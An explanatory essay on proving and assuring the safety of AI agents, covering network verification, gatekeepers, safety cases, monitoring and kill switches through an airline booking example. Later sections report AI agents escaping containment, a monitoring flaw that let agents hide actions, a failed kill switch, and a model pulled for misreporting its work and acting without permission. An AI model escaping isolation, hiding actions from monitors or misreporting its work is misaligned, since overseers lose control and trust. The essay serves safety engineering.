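| Range of b | Highest h₁ | Highest h₂ | Bound on the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | €250 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2 | 0.5 | €250 |

This proves the lower limit. The true maximum is €200, and a tool can find it by treating "a is at least b" and "a is less than b" as separate cases, so that each neuron follows a simple formula in each case. But each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Good tools avoid checking most of them by ruling out many at once, but deep networks remain difficult because the slack in the ranges builds up from layer to layer.

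### From ACAS Xu to larger networks

The best-known early success involved ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. Researchers had compressed its huge table of advice into 45 neural networks with 300 neurons each. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks. For example, they proved that the networks they tested will not report that the drone is clear of conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They also found an input that violated another property. They proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete, about as hard in the worst case as the problem Yao describes, but they could still verify these ones.

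Verification tools have since been applied to much larger networks, mostly to check narrower properties. From 2022, the field's annual competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. The tools usually check that small changes to the pixels of one particular picture don't change the label. They do best when only a few pixels can change. The agent in the Oversight Game experiments was a language model with 30 billion parameters, more than 200 times as many as VGG-16, and it was not especially large for a language model.

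A statistical method called randomised smoothing can handle bigger networks because it uses only their outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) added random noise to a picture many times and took the label the network gave most often. They could then show, with 99.9% confidence, that no change to the picture below a certain size would alter that label. The guarantee covers the label chosen across the noisy copies, not the original network's answer.

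Researchers have also proved some properties of the type of network used in language models. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that a small model's judgment of a review as positive or negative would stay the same if the numbers representing one or two of its words changed slightly. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on how often tiny models correctly picked the largest of a few numbers. They worked out how the models did it and used this to shorten the proofs. Their property is richer than the 2020 one because it concerns correct answers over all inputs, not just stability around one input. But it is also easy to specify, since "largest" can be defined in one line.

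These proofs also have a trusted base. Many verification tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020) exploited this difference to find slightly altered images that fooled networks a tool had declared safe against such changes.

### Why nobody has proved a language model honest or harmless

Suppose the passenger asks whether she is entitled to a refund, and the agent tells her she isn't. To prove that the model never lies about this, someone would first have to define a lie in a formula. The definition would have to cover what the model treats as true as well as the facts, because a model given the wrong fare rules could make a false statement without lying. Nobody can yet reliably read what a model treats as true from its parameters. Harmlessness is even harder to define, because a sentence that helps one passenger can leave another stranded.

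The range of inputs is another obstacle. A proof about one picture covers every small change to its pixels, but a small change to a sentence can reverse its meaning, and two sentences with the same meaning can have no words in common. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an attacker can choose from 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 tokens. The agent also runs the model again after each tool call, so a proof about one pass would cover little of what the agent does over a long task.

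Better proof-writing AI may help with size and the number of cases. Given the results on VERINA, proofs about networks of 30 billion parameters may become feasible. But a faster prover can't supply the missing definition of honesty. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves expect that the powerful systems people can prove safe will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy". They would use neural networks to discover methods, then have AI rewrite those methods as ordinary code with proofs.

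Narrower claims about language models are more realistic to prove. Someone might prove that a certain component of a model never responds to a certain kind of input, or that a small classifier still flags a message after minor changes to it. For refunds, the airline can already get a stronger guarantee by proving that its permission check never approves more than €300, whatever text the model produces. However, no such check covers what the agent tells the passenger about her rights.

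## Guarantees about the physical and social world

A permission check can cap a refund at €300, but whether the passenger reaches Lisbon before noon depends on the storm, the ground crew and what 180 other stranded people do. Proving anything about the passenger's arrival requires a mathematical description of these factors. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose writing such descriptions for AI systems that could do serious harm, and using them to give each system a measurable guarantee. They call this approach Guaranteed Safe AI.

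### World model, specification and verifier

The approach has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model and produces evidence that others can audit.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that the specification should reflect a level of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. They also say the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too many possibilities. That is a lot to model. If the airline's specification is that nobody gets stranded, the world model has to cover the weather, connection times, visa rules and the other airlines whose agents are booking the same seats.

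The strongest guarantee is a proof certificate, which shows that the system never breaks the specification in any case the world model allows. A proven upper limit on the probability of a violation is weaker but often more realistic. An estimate of that limit that approaches the right value with more computation is weaker still. On the night of the storm, the agent may have to act while the estimate is still too low.

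Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models by how much safety they would give if they worked:

| Level | World model | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions buried in the training data | A language model that has read about storms |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A neural network that predicts delays |
| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, tested against ones that people wrote | Learned models of how delays spread, compared with the airline's own |
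| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | The same models after dispatchers and meteorologists have checked every part |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physics | The braking of an airport shuttle |
| 5 | None, because the rule holds in every possible world | A refund limit that software enforces |

One system can have guarantees at different levels. The airline can have a level 5 guarantee about refunds and a level 2 guarantee about missed connections, as long as nobody presents the level 2 guarantee as level 5.

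### A gatekeeper's decision

A gatekeeper is an AI system that works out the real-world consequences of what another AI system does and keeps that system within agreed limits. The term comes from *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), which describes a plan to check a whole system before anyone uses it. A gatekeeper can also check one action at a time and allow it only if the probability of harm is below a set limit.

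Suppose the agent plans to send the passenger to Lisbon through Madrid tonight, and harm means that she gets stuck in Madrid. The gatekeeper has three world models, which make different predictions about the storm. Each model's weight is the probability that it is correct.

| World model | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The storm passes to the north | 0.70 | 0.0001 | 0.00007 |
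| The storm slows down over the sea | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.00025 |
| The storm turns towards Madrid | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

The products add up to about 0.0103, so if the limit is 0.02, the plan passes on average. In the worst case, the probability of harm is 0.2, ten times the limit, so a gatekeeper that uses the worst case rejects the plan.

Which of these is right depends on where the weights come from. If the airline has records of thousands of similar storms and about one in 20 turned south, the odds are roughly known and the average is a sensible guide. If the three models are guesses by three forecasters who have never seen such a storm, the odds are unknown and no data supports the 0.05. Economists call this kind of unknown odds Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. The average is fragile in this case, because the plan would fail if the last weight were just under 0.10 instead of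 0.05.

Judging a plan by its worst case doesn't require weighting the models, but someone has to decide which models to include. If one of them has Madrid airport burning down, the gatekeeper will never send anyone there. Rejecting the plan also does harm, because the passenger is then certain to spend the night on the airport floor.

Dalrymple's programme thesis combines the two methods. The probability of an unsafe outcome must be below the limit for every plausible starting condition. The gatekeeper averages over events with known odds, such as a technical fault in a plane, and takes the worst case over the rest.

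### A bound on harm from Bayesian weights

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, get the weights from data. Each theory starts with a prior weight. After each observation, software multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Theories that predict badly lose weight. Bengio and colleagues then look for an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true theory, without knowing which theory that is.

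Suppose first that the observations are independent and come from a source that never changes. The true theory's weight then approaches 1 as data accumulates. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, the probability of harm is no higher than predicted by a "cautious" theory, the one with the highest product of weight and harm. In the example, that theory is the storm turning towards Madrid, so the gatekeeper uses 0.2 and rejects the plan. But the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, and the weather on successive nights is not independent.

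Another of their results does not assume independence. The gatekeeper ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and the theories ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm probability among the theories it kept. With α at 0.1, the gatekeeper drops the theory that the storm turns towards Madrid, because its weight of 0.05 is less than 0.1 times the combined weight of 1. The highest remaining harm probability is 0.001, and the plan passes. With α at 0.04, the gatekeeper keeps the theory and the plan fails.

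The choice of α determines how far anyone can trust the answer. The limit holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory).

If the three theories started with weights of 1/3 each, an α of 0.1 gives a guarantee with just under 70% confidence, and 0.04 gives just under 88%. For 99% confidence, α has to be below about 0.003. With a million theories that started with equal weights, α would have to be below one in 100 million, so the gatekeeper would have to take into account theories that the data had almost ruled out.

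These guarantees assume that the true theory is on the list with a weight above zero. If Madrid's air traffic controllers go on strike and no theory on the list allows for strikes, the theorems guarantee nothing.

The data can also mislead. Suppose two theories differ only in that one predicts when passengers get stranded and the other predicts when the airline's records show them as stranded. As long as the records are accurate, no observation can distinguish the theories. An agent that learns to close complaints unread would make the records look better while passengers remained stranded. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small enough α keeps both theories under consideration, so the gatekeeper can block the first attempt to tamper with the records if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

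They tested the method in a small game. An agent chose among ten options up to 25 times, learning as it went which ones gave high rewards. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game, so the agent's goal conflicted with its safety. There were only 1,024 possible reward rules, so software could compute every weight. When α was close to 0, the gatekeeper blocked almost everything, and the agent was safe but got little reward. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent, and the gatekeeper usually underestimated the danger of options that had a 50% chance of exploding. At values in between, it did slightly better or slightly worse than a gatekeeper that simply took the average.

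This result is disappointing for the cautious method, given how simple the game was. The game also shows why limiting the risk of each action isn't enough. Even a gatekeeper that knows the true theory and allows any option with up to a 10% chance of exploding could let the agent run a 93% risk of an explosion over 25 choices.

Bengio and colleagues list several open problems. Nobody knows how to stop the gatekeeper from being far too cautious, how to compute the weights for realistic theories, or how to find the cautious theory quickly enough. A full theory of the world would also be too large to handle, so the method needs to work with partial ones. Harm would have to be defined in ordinary language and then translated into something that can be assigned a probability. If a neural network estimates the risk, the agent might learn to find plans whose risk the network underestimates.

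Scientist AI, a system that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, could supply these probabilities. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, such as how likely a given action is to cause harm. Neither part would have goals of its own. People could use the system for research or as a gatekeeper for an ordinary agent. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

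The Scientist AI proposal assumes that a system trained only to explain and predict won't acquire goals, and that its probabilities will accurately reflect what it doesn't know. It also assumes that people won't turn it into an agent. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds, he argues that a trivial loop is enough to turn a tool into an agent. Someone can ask the tool for the best next action, carry it out and ask again. This seems right, so Scientist AI could make the airline's agent safer without stopping anyone else from building an agent out of it.

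### ARIA's change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on gatekeepers since mid-2024. ARIA (2024) described a gatekeeper that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a given job, such as balancing an electricity grid or improving clinical trials.

Under the original plan, AI systems would help experts write a mathematical model of the grid, and people would audit every change to it. Another AI system would search for a proof that the grid's controller was safe, and a small verified program would check the proof. The controller would go into use only if the proof passed. Dalrymple, who directed the programme, wanted to show by its end that such a controller could beat existing operations in at least one area worth billions of pounds.

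His sample specification requires a probability below one in 10,000 that anyone suffers a harm they would not have suffered if the AI had done nothing. This settles one of the difficulties in defining harm, the choice of default, but doing nothing may not be a suitable default for an airline. An idle agent would meet the specification, as it would any rule that only forbids things. And if the limit applied separately to each of the airline's 100,000 daily booking changes, the agent could harm up to ten people a day and still meet it.

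ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) reports that Dalrymple cancelled the machine-learning part because he now expected ordinary frontier models to gain most of the necessary skills anyway. Nora Ammann has replaced him as director, and he is now an adviser. Ammann reports in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million set aside for the machine-learning part went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

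ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the page for the £59 million programme, announces that the agency also cancelled its next call for projects on physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. The gatekeeper plan had relied on the assumption that the most dangerous AI models would not be openly available, which ARIA concluded was false. Gatekeepers can't protect people from models that anyone can run without them. Ammann adds that an international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

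These reasons don't include a failed attempt to prove a power grid safe, but the programme isn't evidence that such a proof is possible, either. The team on the physical project that ARIA highlights, which concerns supplies of medicines, has done groundwork for a guarantee by interviewing more than 80 professionals, building mathematical models of the supply chain and identifying promising uses.

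The newest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week sprints, with a separate team attacking each system they produce. The agency has not yet announced the winners of its previous cybersecurity call. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

### Objections about modelling the world

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that researchers won't get strong guarantees of this kind against the major threats from AI any time soon. Three of his objections concern the world model.

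**Proofs are about symbols.** Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that bugs would not make its onboard software fail. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or that a transistor wouldn't break on the way down. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. Removing every software failure would therefore be well worth doing, but it would only cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

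**The worst threats are too complex to model.** Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. To prove that it never makes anything harmful, someone would have to predict what an unfamiliar virus does to a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, which was close to the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated, and an infection can last for weeks. False information is perhaps even harder to model, because its effect depends on who passes it on to whom.

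**Nobody can measure the starting conditions.** Even a perfect model of the body requires data on the body's current state. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes, and the brain would have changed long before they finished. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this point, noting that even with perfect physics, we can't tell whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

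Omohundro replies that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary life. This doesn't help much, because no computer can apply those laws to a human body. He answers Rice's theorem by saying that people can design things to be verifiable. That works for a lock or a computer chip, but not for a virus or a passenger.

Hatfield-Dodds's objection is more general. He thinks that a world model, a specification and a verifier only shift the safety problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong and why. He likes formal verification as one method among several, but he thinks many papers claim too much for it.

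ARIA's revised plan partly supports him. Ammann expects that as AI gets better at finding proofs, people will increasingly have to place their trust in the specifications and assumptions. She suggests that models of the climate or epidemics may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, though a consistent model of a storm can still predict the wrong path.

### Conservative models and narrow claims

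Dalrymple and colleagues reply, among other things, that any approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down where others can criticise them. This is a good answer to Hatfield-Dodds, provided that people read them. His own method of thinking through threats also produces a list of assumptions, but a list in ordinary English is easier to misread and harder to check for gaps than a world model.

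They also argue, less convincingly, that an AI system must predict the world well to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate world models must be possible. But an agent can do harm without an accurate world model. The airline's agent, for example, can strand a passenger because it lacks information about a visa rule. A capable system's knowledge may also be spread across billions of parameters, where nobody can audit it.

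Another reply is to include the model's errors in the guarantee. As with errors over long tasks, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps, where ε is here the highest chance that the model is wrong at any one step. A vehicle that consults its model ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety for that hour is only about 96.5%. The guarantee also requires knowing ε. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a detailed model together with a simpler one that software can verify, and measure the error between them. But the error measured on 300 calm nights doesn't reliably predict the error in the first bad storm.

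The most important reply is that a guarantee may not need an accurate model. A conservative model includes everything that could happen and much that couldn't, so a plan that is safe in every modelled case is safe in the real one. Such a model allows each person a range of behaviour instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier checks every possibility in that range.

A narrow claim takes even less work to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. Engineers would only have to prove that the machine compares each order with a list and refuses any match. This proof would only involve strings of letters, so no one would have to simulate a human body. Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson mostly criticize a broader claim, that the machine never makes anything harmful. That claim also comes from Dalrymple and colleagues, who propose proving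 that the risk from any given sequence is below a conservative limit.

The narrow claim is useful, but it doesn't cover dangerous sequences that nobody has listed or machines without the check. The broad claim can't be established. Software proofs have similar limits. A programmer can prove that a program never sends a message to anyone outside the airline. But if the agent has to write to hotels, nobody can prove that its ordinary messages won't trigger an unknown bug in a hotel's booking system.

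### A driverless shuttle

Driving is a good test because engineers understand the physics of cars very well but the behaviour of the people around them much less well. Suppose the airline runs a driverless shuttle between terminals and wants to prove that it never hits the vehicle in front. Both are moving at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). The shuttle takes half a second to react and can then slow down by at least 4 metres per second every second. In the conservative model, the vehicle in front can brake at any moment, at twice that rate.

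- The shuttle needs 10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 4) = 17.5 metres to stop.
- The vehicle in front needs at least 10²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 metres.
- The shuttle must therefore keep a gap of at least 17.5 − 6.25 = 11.25 metres.

This proof holds for any driver in front, whether drunk, distracted or cautious. It doesn't require a model of the driver's brain, so Dickson's objections about complexity and starting conditions don't apply.

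On an icy road, the shuttle might slow by only 1 metre per second every second, and it then needs 55 metres to stop. If the vehicle in front is on a salted patch, the shuttle needs a gap of almost 49 metres to be safe. The proof is still valid, but one of its assumptions is now false, and the shuttle crashes. The airline could include ice in the model all year round. To keep its current gap, the shuttle would then have to slow to about 16 km/h, and a three-kilometre transfer would take 11 minutes instead of five. A passenger with 35 minutes between flights might miss the second one as a result.

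Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a driverless car should constantly check whether its assumptions still hold, and switch to a simpler backup with a shorter list of rules if they don't. This is a sensible compromise, though the car may not detect that a road is icy until it brakes.

Guarantees about pedestrians are harder. The shuttle takes three seconds to stop from 10 metres per second, and somebody walking briskly covers about six metres in that time. If the model assumes that any pedestrian could step out at any moment, the shuttle has to slow down whenever someone is within about six metres of its path, which is all the time outside an airport terminal. The airline will probably settle for a narrower claim that excludes people who step out at the last second, even though they are the most likely to get hit.

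People also change their behaviour in response to the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them. A model based on last year's traffic could then be wrong because drivers have learned that the shuttle gives way. A model of the airline's passengers could fail in the same way if they find out that the booking agent gives priority to anyone who mentions a funeral.

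Real vehicles provide evidence for both sides. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified software such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even in a helicopter with people on board. This is a strong result about a physical machine, but the claim was only that hackers couldn't take over certain software. It didn't cover whether the helicopter would stay in the air.

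An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows what a world model can miss. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then pulled over, which is normally the safe thing to do after a collision, and dragged her about six metres because she was underneath it. A better model of braking would have made no difference. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that accurate predictions alone don't show that a system is safe, because errors in its observations, memory or actions can also lead to unsafe decisions.

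Driverless cars do not come with a proof that they won't crash, and the companies that run them rely heavily on counting accidents. If a car drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, that record only rules out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about three per million miles, by the same reasoning as for the airline's 500 simulated cancellations. Dalrymple and colleagues infer a lower rate from such a record, saying that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles. The airline should therefore prove that the shuttle keeps its distance under stated road conditions, and also count failures on the nights when those conditions don't hold.

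## Safety assurance when the system is deployed

Before the airline lets its agent change real bookings, someone has to decide whether a proof, some tests and a manager with a stop button are enough. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision so that other people can challenge them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries relied on such arguments long before AI developers became interested in them.

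### A small safety case for the airline

A safety case consists of claims about the system, evidence for them, and an argument for why the evidence supports them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds the scope in which the case holds. For the airline, the main claim might be that this version of the agent, with its current nine tools, strands no more than two adult passengers a day when it rebooks them after a cancelled flight.

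*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety outright from claims that it holds only under stated constraints. The airline's claim states its constraints, so it is easier to defend than "the agent is safe". It rests on four smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never cancels a seat before the passenger has a usable replacement | A machine-checked proof about the permission check | Another tool also frees the seat |
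| Passengers can really travel on their replacement flights | 3,000 simulated rebookings without a failure | Real passengers have needs that the simulation lacks |
| Staff learn of a run of bad rebookings within 15 minutes | Records of how fast alarms caught errors that the airline had planted | The alarm uses the same faulty data as the agent |
| The duty manager can stop the agent, and has the authority to do so | Timed drills and a written rule | She first has to phone a director, who is asleep |

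The proof supports only the first claim. The others depend on tests, monitoring and human authority, and further proofs about the permission check would not make them more likely to be true.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a much longer case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The case records possible "defeaters", like those in the last column above, and "warrants", which state what each step of the argument depends on. To get from the four smaller claims to the main one, the airline needs the warrant that the agent has no other way to strand a passenger. This warrant is false, because if the flight-status feed fails, the agent does nothing and passengers spend the night at the airport, even though all four claims are still true. The airline therefore has to add a fifth claim, that staff will find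 stranded passengers even when the feed is down.

RobotCorp's case supports a decision to fund more work, not a decision to deploy. RobotCorp argues only that someone could make a full case once the controls exist and the evidence meets its targets. An airline should make this kind of early case too, because discovering that no evidence could support a claim costs much less before building the agent than afterwards.

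### How aviation certification uses proof

Aviation regulators have accepted formal proof as evidence for years, but only for specific purposes. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could cause a crash. Under DO-333, a 2011 supplement, developers can meet some of them with formal analysis instead of reviews or tests. Airbus, for example, used proofs instead of unit tests for some of the A380's software.

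Developers have to justify the claim that their verification method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it is false. They also have to state and defend the method's assumptions. If they prove a property of the source code, they must show that it is still true of the compiled program, and they still have to test that program on the real hardware.

Testing alone can't show that aviation software meets its safety targets. A failure that would cause a crash should happen less than about once per billion flight hours, and showing this with 95% confidence would take one aircraft about 340,000 years of continuous flight without a failure. The standard therefore concentrates on how developers specified, built and checked the software.

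DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, doesn't apply to a booking agent, but an airline that runs one can still use the standard's method of replacing some tests with proof. A proof can replace most tests of the logic in the agent's permission check, but the airline still needs to test whether the check works when the reservation system takes 40 seconds to reply.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

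Suppose the agent passes 3,000 independent simulated rebookings without a failure. As with the 500 simulated cancellations, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which such a clean run would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

At 100,000 changes a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 100 failures a day. The true number may well be lower, but the tests can't show that, so they fall far short of supporting the airline's main claim of no more than two a day.

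Showing a failure rate of two in 100,000 would take about 150,000 tests without a failure. An airline task cost about 80 cents under Soteria, so the tests would cost about $120,000, which an airline can afford. If one test fails, the airline can't fix the fault and continue the count, because the repaired agent is a different system.

The harder problem is that the trials may not be independent. Suppose the 3,000 rebookings come from 30 simulated storms with 100 passengers each, and any failure in a storm affects every passenger in it. The airline has then run only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10% of storms. Adding another 100 passengers to each storm would double the number of rebookings without lowering the bound. The airline needs to simulate more storms, including some unlike any it has seen.

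### What a perfect proof leaves uncovered

Now suppose the proof that the agent never cancels a seat too early is flawless. The guarantee can still fail in practice in three ways, to which the airline assigns these yearly probabilities:

- A rule is missing, for example because nobody realised that marking a passenger as a no-show also frees her seat: 2%.
- The model is wrong, for example because "confirmed" sometimes means a place on the waiting list: 1%.
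- Enforcement fails, for example because a program gets around the permission check: 0.5%.

The probability that at least one of these happens in a year is at most

2% + 1% + 0.5% = 3.5%.

This bound holds whether or not the three are independent. If they are, the exact figure is 3.47%. Over ten years the bound is 35%, or about 30% if the years are independent too.

A better prover wouldn't reduce the total. Halving the chance of a missing rule would bring it down to 2.5%, while making enforcement perfect would only bring it down to 3%. On these numbers, the airline should spend its next month looking for missing rules.

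These probabilities are assumptions, and nobody has decades of records on booking agents from which to estimate them. As with a gatekeeper's bound on harm, the total is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it, and it leaves out any kind of failure that nobody listed. It also measures how likely the guarantee is to break, not how many people suffer when it does. A waiting-list error might strand one passenger on a quiet day but 180 during a storm.

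### Changes that end a case's validity

A safety case describes one system in one setting, and either can change overnight.

The proof still holds when the airline installs a new version of the language model, because the permission check works the same way whatever the model requests. But the 3,000 tests are now evidence about a system the airline no longer uses, and the new version may be worse. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal account that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and would go ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

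A new tool can undermine the proof. If the airline adds a tool that splits a family's booking in two, and the reservation system briefly releases the seats during the split, the agent can lose a seat without cancelling anything.

Changing the agent's permissions can have the same effect, even without a new tool. If someone lets the agent correct passport details, it can change a passenger's nationality, and the document check will then clear her for a route through London. The rule and the proof are unchanged, but a route can now count as "usable" even if she can't travel on it.

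People change their behaviour as well. The airline may have run its trial with clerks who looked up every wheelchair user's connection. After six months without a problem, they stop looking. The software hasn't changed, but part of the evidence depended on the clerks' checks.

The arrival of other agents is perhaps the hardest change to notice, because they belong to somebody else. Suppose a hotel introduces an agent that cancels a room whenever the guest's flight changes, and the airline's agent looks for a new flight whenever a passenger has no room for her overnight stop. Each time the airline's agent changes the flight, the hotel's agent cancels the next room, and the two can keep changing the same passenger's bookings all night.

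### Monitoring, and when to reopen the case

The airline has to monitor whether its assumptions still hold, as well as what happens to passengers. Gate staff can record how many rebooked passengers they turn away, and why. Software can compare every change in the reservation system with the permission check's log. A change with no matching approval means something bypassed the check, even if no passenger has complained yet.

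It also needs to decide in advance how many failures are too many. If the agent's true average is two stranded passengers a day, and the cases are independent, seven or more in one day should happen by chance less than twice a year, so seven is a reasonable trigger for an immediate review. Storm nights need a separate trigger because their failures come in clusters.

Alerts need a fallback in case nobody answers them. The journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that OpenAI's training guidelines call for software to pause a run automatically if no one acknowledges a priority alert in time. The airline could apply the same rule to its deployed agent, pausing it if the duty manager doesn't acknowledge an alert within ten minutes.

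Monitors also have gaps. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two nonprofits found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

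In 2026, agents under test at several laboratories reached real outside systems, so developers have to check isolation while a system is running. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the first incident were insufficient. Before resuming training on October 1, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such attempts as continuous and concludes that developers shouldn't rely on isolation alone for highly capable models.

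The airline should reopen its safety case before any planned change to the model, tools or permissions, and immediately if failures pass the trigger or a defeater turns out to be true. It should also reopen the case on a fixed date, perhaps once a year, because visa rules and passengers' habits change without the airline planning it.

Reopening the safety case may mean redoing only part of it. A new model requires new tests, while a new tool requires rechecking the proof and the rules. During this work, the agent can keep searching for flights while clerks handle cancellations. Someone whose bonus depends on keeping the queue short shouldn't decide whether the agent gets its full powers back.

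### Testing the stop button

Stopping an agent is a function like any other, and it can fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed during the September incident. OpenAI has since built a new one, called Control Room, for its research computers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how it works:

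1. Each research job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier.
2. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
3. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, that software refuses the request. The job's own code may still be running, but it gets nothing more from the model.

OpenAI's Control Room system can take up to 35 seconds to stop a model, because it stores each permission briefly to cope with the volume of requests. If the system fails, model output stops too, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system. These are good design choices, since a job can't keep a model running by ignoring the order to stop.

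At the airline, 100,000 changes a day is a little over one a second, so a 35-second delay would let through about 40 more changes, or about 400 on a night ten times as busy. The airline should measure this by stopping the agent under a simulated storm load and counting the changes that still reach the reservation system. It should repeat the drill with the stop service switched off, and again at three in the morning with whoever is on duty.

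The shutdown drill has to include the clerks at the desk, who take over when the agent stops. An agent that stops whenever its stop service fails is safer in most respects, but if that service failed at the height of the storm, the agent's whole queue would go to a handful of clerks. Some rebookings would also be half finished. For example, a passenger whose new seat was confirmed before the old one was cancelled would hold two seats, one of which somebody else may need.

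Rollback means returning to an earlier state. For software, the old version must still be available and work with the current tools and data. The airline can confirm this only by switching back to it. To test rollback for bookings, the airline can let the agent make 500 changes in a copy of the reservation system, reverse them all, and compare the result with the original.

Rollback is easier in a copy of the system than in the real one, where other people buy the seats that the agent gives up. If one in ten of those 40 late changes can't be reversed, four passengers need a clerk to find them another way to travel. Rollback also can't unsend a message, so the test should include sending a correction and counting how many passengers read it before they leave home.

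### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before training

An agent can do damage before it is deployed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well, so an agent with real tools is already acting while it learns. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such training run. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

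卜 says the documentation should cover how the training discourages bad behaviour and how the developer isolates and monitors the model. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. A research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every related run at once if a new problem could invalidate the case.

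The dissent report is a particularly good idea, and the airline could copy it with a few days' work. The proposal's main gap was its scope. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the proposal covered only reinforcement learning, not OpenAI's internal use of its models or their release to customers.

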